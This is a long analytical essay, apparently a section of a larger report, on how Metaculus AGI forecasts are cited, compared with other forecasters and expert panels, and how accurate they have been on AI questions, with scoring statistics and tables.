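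Even good early-warning questions may do little to reduce disagreement about AI risk by 2030. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that pairs of people with opposing views typically differed by 22.7 percentage points in their forecasts of existential catastrophe. One of the best questions was expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points when it resolved.

Another answer is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) split accurate forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the other group is likely to work hard and reach a sensible forecast, the best strategy is to do the same. Organizers can score everyone within days, even on a question about 2100.

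In a randomized experiment on questions with known answers, scoring forecasters on how well they matched each other's estimates worked as well as ordinary scoring, and both methods beat a control group that had no incentive to be accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can reward laziness. If three people have to match each other's estimates of pandemic deaths over the next century, they can all win by answering zero. Shared bias is an equally serious problem, since a forecaster who expects everyone else to underestimate AI risk scores higher by underestimating it too. To use this method, Metaculus would need groups that can't see other people's forecasts, because anyone can currently copy the crowd's number from the page.

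Reputation can also help, since people don't want to look careless or dishonest now. One commenter on Besiroglu's post suggested treating forecasters who put points before accuracy as defectors who should feel bad. But this pressure works best on people who publish their reasoning, because a forecaster who enters 0.1% on Metaculus without explanation has little reputation at stake.

### Samotsvety's 25%

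In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) would take over by 2100. The forecast assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became capable of this. Eli Lifland compiled answers from eleven members, dropped the highest and lowest, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

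A reader asked why Metaculus' figure was ten times lower, at 2–2.5%. That figure came from Besiroglu's (2019) results page for the *Ragnarök series*.

The two forecasts were about different events. An AI that seized power and left most people alive would count toward Samotsvety's forecast but not as near-extinction on Metaculus. Conversely, an AI failure could kill billions of people without any takeover. If both figures were right, at least nine in ten takeovers would have to leave more than 5% of the population alive. That is possible, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the forecasts.

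Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. This is closer to Metaculus' forecasts for roughly the same event, which ran from 50% down to 15% in late 2025, depending on when AGI arrives. The forecasts are three years apart and use different definitions of AGI, but the two groups don't seem to disagree much on this question.

Lifland attributed the remaining difference mainly to shallow research by Metaculus forecasters. Metaculus rewarded people for forecasting on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's long report on AI risk. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read it, and the group had discussed it over several weeks. Metaculus also lets anyone take part, while Samotsvety picked its members for their accuracy.

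The extra reading could have made Samotsvety's members better informed or drawn them towards the report's way of thinking. Many were also effective altruists, so Lifland separately combined the forecasts of the five who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining. The result was 14%, well below 25% but still about six times the Metaculus figure.

The method of combining forecasts may explain much of the remaining gap. Samotsvety asked about a takeover directly, while the Metaculus figure came from a chain of questions. The choice of aggregate also matters. When Dickens multiplied out the Ragnarök chain, he got 12.16% with the community prediction and 3.66% with the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that pushed low probabilities lower. If the 2–2.5% also came from the Metaculus Prediction, ordinary Metaculus users may have been much closer to Samotsvety than the well-known comparison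 suggests.

Samotsvety's members also disagreed widely with each other. Their individual forecasts of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a wider spread than the gap between the two groups.

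## How Metaculus numbers came to be cited

Metaculus' AGI dates became a topic of discussion in April 2022, while the median forecast for weakly general AI was moving earlier. On 12 April, Leong told EA Forum readers that Metaculus expected "the first AGI" in 2036, and put his doubts about the criteria in a footnote. Six days later, Alexander opened his discussion of AI in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* with "Everyone's been talking about this Metaculus question".

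People wanted numerical forecasts of when AGI would arrive, but few were available. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, had read dozens of effective altruists who thought AI was coming soon, and almost none of them gave a figure. A popular reply began with three Metaculus forecasts, all with quartiles, and included the caveats that an AI could meet the criteria without being able to replace all human work and that new forecasters had just arrived. The other estimates it listed were less precise, including a remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that AGI was 10 to 20 years away.

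Our World in Data brought the forecasts to a much wider audience. Its founder, Max Roser, wrote an article on AI timelines that the World Economic Forum republished as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). Roser reported that in November 2022 Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance of AGI by 2040. He also explained that they were "not experts in AI" and told readers where to find the definition. The World Economic Forum still put "experts" in the title, although 315 of the 1,128 people covered by his chart (28%) were Metaculus forecasters. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, 315 forecasts are worth only about 65 equally weighted ones.

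In February 2023, Aldred (2023) shared Roser's Our World in Data article on the EA Forum in *AI timelines*. The article presented Metaculus' forecasts to the same community that had first circulated them.

### Epoch AI's weights

In its 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI quoted Metaculus and also rated numerically how much to trust it. Each staff member estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on that topic. Epoch AI then scaled the estimates to add up to 1 and averaged them.

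| Judgment-based forecast | Weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |

The weights only compare sources with each other, so the 0.23 doesn't mean that the staff saw a 23% chance of Metaculus being well calibrated. With only two sources, for example, chances of 40% and 80% would produce the same weights as chances of 4% and 8%. Epoch AI asked readers not to take the weights too literally.

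The staff gave Metaculus' 314 forecasters nearly three times as much weight as a survey of published AI researchers. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, so 63% of the weight went to Metaculus or to people who had done well there.

Metaculus made little difference to Epoch AI's weighted combination of forecasts, which gave a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation without Metaculus gives 55%, because the other heavily weighted sources had similar forecasts.

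### Later uses

In 2025, Benjamin Todd reviewed expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. His article, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compares five groups: AI company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters, a panel of superforecasters, and Samotsvety. Todd criticized Metaculus' definition of AGI and suspected that its forecasters were unusually interested in AI. He gave some weight to every group and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility. Despite his doubts about the Metaculus forecast, it is the one graphed at the top of the article.

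Campaigners use the numbers too. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, begins the list in its *Timelines to AGI* with Metaculus' 50% chance of weak AGI "by 2027". The phrase could mean by the start of 2027 or by the end. In July 2025, when Metaculus showed a median of 2 May 2027, only the second meaning was correct.

The news service Improve the News has a page called *Metaculus* that prints forecasts as single sentences, such as a 10% chance that China will attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. This format loses less of a yes-or-no forecast than of a date forecast, because a yes-or-no forecast is only a probability. But the sentence omits the date of the forecast, and a 10% chance for "during 2026" is much more alarming in November than in January.

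### Why the number was easy to quote

In 2022, a writer who wanted a forecast date for AGI had few places to look besides Metaculus. Researchers had surveyed AI experts, but a survey is out of date as soon as something surprising happens. Metaculus had a current forecast that anyone could look up for free, and a record of its past forecasts going back to 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, now one of the main alternatives, published its first results only in November 2025.

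The graph probably helped as much as the date, because a line that falls by decades is newsworthy in itself. The Decoder illustrated its 2023 article with screenshots of both AGI graphs. In a post that March, Leong asked whether the falling dates were the "fire alarm" for AGI that Yudkowsky had said would never come. Metaculus encourages this use of its forecasts, and its menu has a link for journalists.

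The format also makes the number easy to misquote. The general AI page on Metaculus shows "15 Apr 2030" as its current estimate, which looks far more precise than it is. Metaculus's question lists show the quartiles beside the median, but a writer who copies the estimate from the question page can easily miss them.

### Two citations, step by step

On 18 April 2022, Alexander reported that the date for the weakly general AI question had dropped to 2033. He described the tests and added that passing them wouldn't necessarily make a system equivalent to a human, "let alone superintelligence". A day later, the New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) used the same date in its title and answered, "That's what the (AI) crowd says."

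The crowd had not forecast an apocalypse, since the question doesn't ask whether AI will harm anyone. The New Savanna post quoted Alexander's caveats in full, and its author wasn't personally worried about rogue AI, so the title was at least partly a joke. Even so, a date for some exam results became a date for the apocalypse in only two steps. Neither post mentioned the quartiles. New Savanna's author did record when he looked at the page, which most people who cite Metaculus don't do.

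The other citation drew on the general AI question. Its median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 and about five years away in early 2025. Todd's caption described this as a fall "from 50 years to five years" but mistakenly called the median a mean.

The same phrase appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND written mainly for US policymakers. The report cites Todd's review and, in a footnote, applies the fall from 50 years to five to Metaculus' criteria for both "weak" and "strong" AGI. The figures fit only the strong criteria, because the median for weakly general AI had fallen from about 30 years away to about two.

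The five-year figure was also out of date. The report's own chapter on forecasting methods puts the Metaculus median at about 2033, which was seven years away. The chapter includes the caveat that Metaculus' criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, but it doesn't name the question or give the quartiles.

Sarma and colleagues explain that language models wrote most of the text and people checked it, correcting drafts that "conflated distinct concepts". The footnote may be a case they missed, though many human writers have also confused the two questions.

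The report, which is meant for officials, cites Metaculus' forecasts in a footnote. The citation doesn't show that any official read the footnote or changed a policy because of it. The report advises planners to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of relying on one date.

Even careful articles become outdated. Todd updated his text in February 2026 to give a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, but the caption still had the five-year figure and a summary table still had numbers from January 2025. TechBullion, a business news site, wrote that Metaculus "currently" gives the same two probabilities. That was true in June 2026, but anyone who read the article in December would have been wrong about the median by almost three years.

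### Putting the quartiles back

The next table restores the quartiles to three of these citations, using the nearest available reading of the right question.

| Citation | Date given | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| New Savanna, April 2022 | 2033 | 2026 to 2044 |
| 80,000 Hours, early 2025 | Five years away | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| RAND, April 2026 | About 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |

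The June 2026 forecast had a median of 2033 for AGI, with quartiles at 2029 and 2041. It therefore gave a one-in-four chance of AGI in less than three years and a one-in-four chance that it would take at least 15. Quoted without that range, "AGI in 2033" sounds like a deadline seven years away. Someone about to start a four-year degree would have had more reason to care about 2029 than 2033, and someone planning a pension might have cared most about 2041.

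Changes in the forecast also look less dramatic. The three-year shift in the general AI median during 2025 could be reported as a delay to AGI, but the old and new medians were each well inside the middle half of the other forecast.

Todd and TechBullion gave only the median and the lower quartile, which is better than giving the median alone but leaves out the late side of the forecast. Adding "and a 25% chance that it comes after 2041" would have included it. Epoch AI gave both ends of the range in October 2022, recording a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 and a 10% chance of no AGI until after 2193. It's hard to read that range as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2039.

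### Metaculus and its rivals in 2026

A writer looking for an AGI forecast now has many more options. TechBullion supplies the figures here for Kalshi and Polymarket.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes the four harder tests | Median of April 2030 (December 2026) |
| Manifold | Same as Metaculus | Average of 2036 (April 2026) |
| Kalshi | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 40% (January 2026) |
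| Polymarket | AGI by 2027 | 9% (by June 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050 (April–May 2026) |

Manifold is hardly a separate source here, because its market copies the Metaculus question's criteria. Only 23 people had traded on it, compared with about 1,800 forecasters on the original. Its 2036 figure is also an average rather than a median.

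Kalshi and Polymarket are much stronger than Metaculus on near-term events that are easy to settle. By November 2026, traders had put $319,365 into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* Kalshi also has reach that Metaculus lacks. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had begun displaying its odds on football matches. That will make people more familiar with market odds, but not with forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

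Expert panels are Metaculus' most serious competition. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the eighth report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gives a median AGI date of 2050, 17 years later than the Metaculus median at about the same time. Part of the gap is due to the panel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This definition doesn't require robotics but is otherwise much more demanding than Metaculus' tests.

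Differences in definition can't explain all such gaps, though. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that, according to Todd, used Metaculus' definition. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Metaculus' own median in September 2022 was 2043, close to the experts' but 17 years earlier than the superforecasters'. A panel of experts is therefore a better source for what experts think, and there is now one that repeats its surveys.

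Metaculus is probably still the first place people look for a single AGI date with a long history behind it. RAND, 80,000 Hours and TechBullion all used it that way in 2026. But writers no longer have to include it. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article from November on whether anyone will be able to score the forecast "AGI 2027", left Metaculus out when it compared three sources of AGI forecasts: the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, the AI Futures Project, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, and its subtitle lists superforecasters, AI researchers, AI company leaders and Todd himself, but not Metaculus.

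Alexander's wording has also changed. In 2022, Alexander wrote that everyone was talking about a Metaculus question. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that people used to go to "prediction markets (or Metaculus)" for good forecasts.

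## How accurate Metaculus has been on AI questions

Aguirre told Filan that people in AI trust the AGI forecast partly because of the site's track record. That record is good for all subjects combined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper comparing human and AI forecasts, reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the community prediction on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 91% sure of each answer would get about the same score.

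The record on AI is weaker, and in 2023 people argued over whether it was any better than guessing.

### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023, a contributor to the EA Forum compared the community's Brier scores across the site's categories. In the "Artificial intelligence" category, the score averaged 0.237 over the life of each question, compared with 0.126 for all subjects. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the contributor concluded that the crowd had performed close to randomly on AI.

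Metaculus replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. The site sorts its AI questions into four categories, and the score of 0.237 came from only one of them. The four categories together had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and the community scored 0.207 on them.

Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is nowhere near chance. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

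p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.09 when p is 10%, 0.21 when it is 30% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd will therefore score badly on hard questions, where the best available probabilities are near 50%. To check whether this could explain the AI score, the staff simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, treating each community prediction as the true probability. The crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

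Metaculus was right that the crowd had some information. A crowd with no information that answered 30% or 70% to every question would be on the right side half the time and average a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

But the simulation only shows that the crowd might have been well calibrated, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. About 37% of the smaller set of AI questions that started the dispute resolved Yes, so someone who answered 37% every time would have been calibrated and scored 0.232. Measured against that score, the crowd's lead shrinks from 0.043 to 0.025. Luck could easily produce a lead that size. If every forecast were a well-calibrated 30% or 70%, the average score on 64 questions would typically land about 0.023 above or below its expected value. The comparison is a little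 unfair to the crowd, because nobody knew in advance that about 37% would resolve Yes.

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, which may be true. Hard questions and poor forecasting both raise the Brier score, so finding out which one raised it requires comparing Metaculus with other forecasters on the same questions.

The evidence of skill is stronger for questions about numbers and dates. On 88 such questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people, the community's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the whole range. On the scale Metaculus used, a single guess made with complete confidence scores the fraction of the range by which it misses, so the community did as well as a guess that misses by about a tenth of the range. Metaculus estimated a less than one in 1,000 chance that bad luck would make the community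 score as poorly as the flat forecast.

A flat curve is easy to beat, though. On a question about how many papers on a subject will appear next year, anyone who looks up last year's count will beat it. Metaculus didn't compare the crowd with simple trend lines, which would have been a harder test. One reader asked for the data because the company had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself. The staff pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which they described as a mess.

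The EA Forum contributor also looked for features that distinguished the badly forecast questions. On 33 AI questions, scores tended to be worse where the community prediction had moved more than was justified by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, with a correlation of 0.36. The contributor tested 17 features, so one apparently significant result is about what chance would produce. The evidence for this pattern is much stronger across 1,374 questions on all subjects. The pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people were overreacting, because surprising news moves a forecast a lot and also makes the earlier forecasts wrong.

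### Too fast or too slow?

A Brier score doesn't show whether a crowd overestimates or underestimates AI progress. Suppose a crowd gives ten advances a 30% chance each and ten others a 70% chance each. If it is calibrated, three from the first group and seven from the second will happen, and it will score 0.21. If only two from the first group and six from the second happen, the crowd was too optimistic about both groups, but it still scores 0.21.

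In its reply, Metaculus referred readers to Charles Dillon, who in July 2021 had studied the direction of the forecasts' errors. He compared the outcomes of 64 resolved AI questions with the community's forecasts, again taken a quarter of the way through each question's life. Prieto describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

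Most of that evidence came from 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied about 17.5 Yes answers, but there were 11. If the questions were independent, a crowd with the right probabilities would see 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. But a slow year for AI affects many questions at once, so the true figure must be higher. The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.203, almost identical to the score expected under perfect calibration, so this kind of bias may not show up in a Brier score. Always answering 30% would have scored 0.197, and any constant answer from 19% to 34% would have beaten the crowd.

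When Dillon included unresolved questions, the date questions also suggested that events were coming later than forecasters expected. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even using the bottom of each of Dillon's probability bands, they should have expected nearly six of those 11 to resolve, and only four did. Dillon included unresolved questions because a question about when something will happen can resolve only once it happens, so the resolved questions overrepresent early events. Seven of the 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than the community's median.

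On 16 questions about quantities, eight results were faster or less safe than the crowd forecast, and eight were slower or safer. But the crowd was overconfident. The middle half of its probability curve should contain the answer about half the time, and it did so on only two of the 16 questions. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about one time in 500.

Some of the misses had little to do with how capable AI was. In one case, a score didn't improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. In another, a system met the technical requirement, but its makers hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question required. In a third, bitcoin miners bought up graphics chips and pushed the price far outside the forecast range.

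Dillon's sample of 64 also left out overdue questions that hadn't been resolved. The person who wrote many of them promised to resolve up to 40, but hadn't done so 18 months later. Including those answers could have changed Dillon's conclusions.

Two years later, Prieto had 69 resolved questions from the prize tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. He used the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed, and checked where the true answer fell on the forecast curve. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster should see answers land equally often in every part of the curve. Taken together, the answers passed that test, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out:

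| Category | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Overestimated |
| Number of research papers | Overestimated |
| Economic measures | Slightly overestimated, possibly by chance |

This is consistent with AI systems getting better at tests faster than people expected, while the money and attention around them grew more slowly. Prieto doubted that the questions were good enough to support this interpretation. One computing measure used a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

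The size of the misses is more worrying than their direction. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve, but when a forecast was too optimistic, the answer was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many answers would fall in the second range as in the first. The average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on the site. Offering prize money evidently hadn't solved the problem. The ordinary community prediction may have missed less badly, because the Metaculus Prediction pushed forecasts towards greater confidence.

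Forecasts on an older, smaller series of questions did better. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered 11 numeric questions in late 2019 and early 2020, scoring 1.77 on average with no sign of bias. They may have been better forecasters or had easier questions, but 11 is too few to tell which.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared his own forecasts with those of Metaculus and of paid forecasters at Hypermind on the same two benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and the other was the 57-subject exam that the general AI question uses. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information and could read Steinhardt's published predictions. They still did notably worse than Metaculus on the exam, where the true score fell far outside their range, but slightly better on MATH. Sarma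 and colleagues count the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt as the best calibrated in this experiment. This result counts in the crowd's favour because one of the benchmarks is part of the site's definition of AGI, but it comes from only two questions.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The studies above end in mid-2023. Most of the forecasts that Prieto scored came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't show how well forecasters predicted the progress that followed.

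Two later Metaculus questions resolved to dates well before the community's forecasts. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The community forecast 28 November 2025, but the question resolved as 3 February 2025, about ten months earlier. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (Metaculus, 2024) asked about ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The median forecast was July 2026 and the lower quartile was June 2025, but the question resolved as 20 December 2024.

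Those crowds had 41 and four members, and both questions have the selection problem that Dillon identified. One was due to stay open until 2079 and the other until 2199, so neither could have resolved by now unless AI passed the test fairly soon. A question with a fixed deadline resolves whether or not AI succeeds by then. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. The best score was about 41% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, so the same question with a deadline one year later would have resolved Yes.

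A survey by the website AI Digest, conducted outside Metaculus, had a larger sample: 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
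| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people were unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. At the time, the Metaculus crowd's median date for general AI was also in 2030, though under a less demanding definition. If people with similar expectations make similar errors, the crowd's forecasts for 2025 were probably reasonably accurate on benchmarks and far too low on revenue, but this is a guess based on the similarity between the two groups.

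The subtitle of Todd's October 2026 review doesn't mention Metaculus. The groups in the review had later AGI dates on the whole, and did worse. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If a leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

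Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but predicted only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI systems to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and they did so in April.

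The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by then. Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to 75% in July 2026. But even this scenario underestimated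 revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The direction of these errors has changed over time, so moving every Metaculus AI date earlier would not reliably correct for them. The forecasters Dillon studied expected too much in 2021, and those Prieto studied slightly overestimated economic measures. The 2025 forecasters underestimated economic measures by almost half.

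The errors within any one period also share causes, so four years of them may provide only a handful of independent pieces of evidence. Todd attributes many of the recent errors to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. If the errors on 64 questions have a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, they provide about as much evidence of the crowd's general bias as nine unrelated questions would.

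### From short questions to AGI dates

The questions that have resolved are mostly short-term. In March 2023, the site's main AI category had 199 questions, which were scheduled to resolve an average of 30 years after publication, and 50 had resolved. Dillon's yes-or-no questions all lasted less than a year, and half lasted 77 days or less.

Metaculus' public record from early 2023 shows how the community prediction's Brier score depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. The number of questions is in brackets.

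| Time before resolution | All subjects | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| Three years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| Five years | 0.278 (8) | – |

The crowd's AI forecasts made a year ahead were no better than answering 50% to every question. The five-year score for all subjects is worse, but it covers only eight questions, so a single wrong 95% forecast adds 0.11 to the average. The three-year score slightly overstates the crowd's skill, because questions that stay open for years resolve No more often, and a forecaster can score well on those just by giving low probabilities.

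On the same 13 AI questions a year ahead, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107, less than half the community's 0.254. If that wasn't luck, some forecasters had useful knowledge that the unweighted median didn't reflect. The AGI dates come from unweighted forecasts too, but weighting by track record might not improve them, because it had slightly reduced accuracy on questions about dates and quantities.

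Prieto's results are more encouraging, since forecasts made about two years before the answer was known were no less accurate than those made less than a year before. The AGI questions have also become easier to compare with Metaculus's record. The median forecast for general AI has fallen from about 50 years away to less than three and a half, and Metaculus has resolved at least some questions forecast that far ahead. The upper quartile is still much further away.

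A question's subject may affect accuracy as much as how far ahead it looks. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI scores on fixed exams, which make up two of the four tests in the general AI question. AI has already passed one of these exams and is probably close to passing the other, so that pessimism can no longer affect the forecast date much. The other two tests, the Turing test and the model car, require someone to organize a contest or set up a robot. Dillon found that forecasters sometimes assumed people would attempt a test when nobody did, which would make their dates too early.

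The weakly general AI question may already be an example. In spring 2023, the crowd gave such a system an even chance of arriving by January 2026, and in early 2025 an even chance by December 2026. The question was still open in early December 2026, after two years in which AI beat nearly everyone's expectations on mathematics and programming tests. One such miss is weak evidence, since it would favor a rival who had put no probability before January 2026 over the 2023 crowd by only two to one. The administrators could also still decide that a system from 2026 qualifies. But any error in the predicted date has so far been on the early side, whereas exam scores rose sooner than forecast.

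If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about the distant future, their shared view would deserve more weight. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than people who expected them by 2030, but chance could explain the difference. Accuracy over one year therefore gave almost no help in choosing between the two groups' AGI dates.

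In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters short-, medium- and long-range questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it combined them partly so that it could later check whether forecasters who were accurate on the short-range questions tended to give particular answers to the long-range ones. In November 2026, Alexander listed a similar problem as unsolved for AI forecasters, which may do worse on less familiar questions than on ordinary ones by an unknown amount.

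Metaculus staff wrote in their 2023 reply that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. They added that forecasters need to understand factors such as hardware supply to predict AGI, but could understand them and still get AGI wrong.

Sarma and colleagues recommend running frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and tracking which kinds of forecasters do best. More benchmark questions may not help much, because people who expect AGI at very different times can agree about benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, disagree about AGI by decades, in large part over how much a high benchmark score indicates about a system's ability to do real work. Tournaments would be more informative about AGI dates if their questions covered results to which the two would assign different probabilities, such as how many paid jobs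 AI systems will be doing on their own in two years.

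## Who the forecasters are and whom they represent

A crowd's forecast might deserve attention because the crowd represents the public, because it represents experts, or because its members were chosen for their accuracy. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a perfectly representative sample of the public would be a poor guide to when a robot will assemble a model Ferrari, and a similar sample of AI researchers would show what researchers think even if most of them were wrong.

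Metaculus doesn't claim that its forecasters are a sample of any population, or that it collects expert opinion. It says in its FAQ that its questions aren't polls, because they ask for predictions rather than preferences and because participants build up a record of accuracy. In the online exchange *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a reader objected to an article that seemed to treat the site's forecasts as expert ones. One of the article's writers agreed that most of the forecasters aren't experts in the subject, but wanted to keep Metaculus in the article because of its track record.

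The claim made for these forecasts is therefore that they are accurate. But the community prediction doesn't give extra weight to forecasters with good records, and Metaculus has retired the aggregate that did. The forecasters are self-selected, and their combined forecasts have done well on other subjects. The FAQ attributes this success to people's separate biases balancing out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The dispute over the AGI forecasts is about whether that condition holds.

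*The Oracle's Fingerprint* calls Metaculus forecasters "an elite population" of calibrated and experienced people, and cites the community's Brier score as evidence. That score measures the accuracy of the median forecast, which can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts beat individual performance by about one standard deviation. A community could therefore have an excellent score even if most of its forecasters were ordinary.

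### What is known about the users

There are no good public data on who Metaculus forecasters are. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) reports that the site "does not collect demographic data". Nobody has published what share of forecasters work in AI, live outside the United States or belong to the effective altruism movement.

Metaculus ran a user survey in 2023, its first in nearly three years. A staff member who posts as christian invited both forecasters and people who only read the forecasts. When Metaculus shared the results, it focused on the website, saying that users liked conditional pairs and that it was adding multiple-choice questions and more questions that resolve quickly. Even a survey that asked about jobs and beliefs would mostly describe the users who chose to answer it.

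Other groups are better documented than Metaculus users. *ForecastBench* (2024) cites research which found that the superforecasters recruited by the Good Judgment Project were 83% men and 74% US citizens, with an average age of 40. The paper's own sample of 500 members of the public was 53% men, and three-quarters were under 35. Metaculus users probably look more like the superforecasters than like that sample, but this is a guess.

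Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can vary a lot with the forecaster's background. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that AI researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), estimated that the Asian-educated group expected a wait about half as long. If few Asian-educated researchers use Metaculus, that would make its dates later than those of researchers worldwide, whereas critics usually suspect that its dates are too early.

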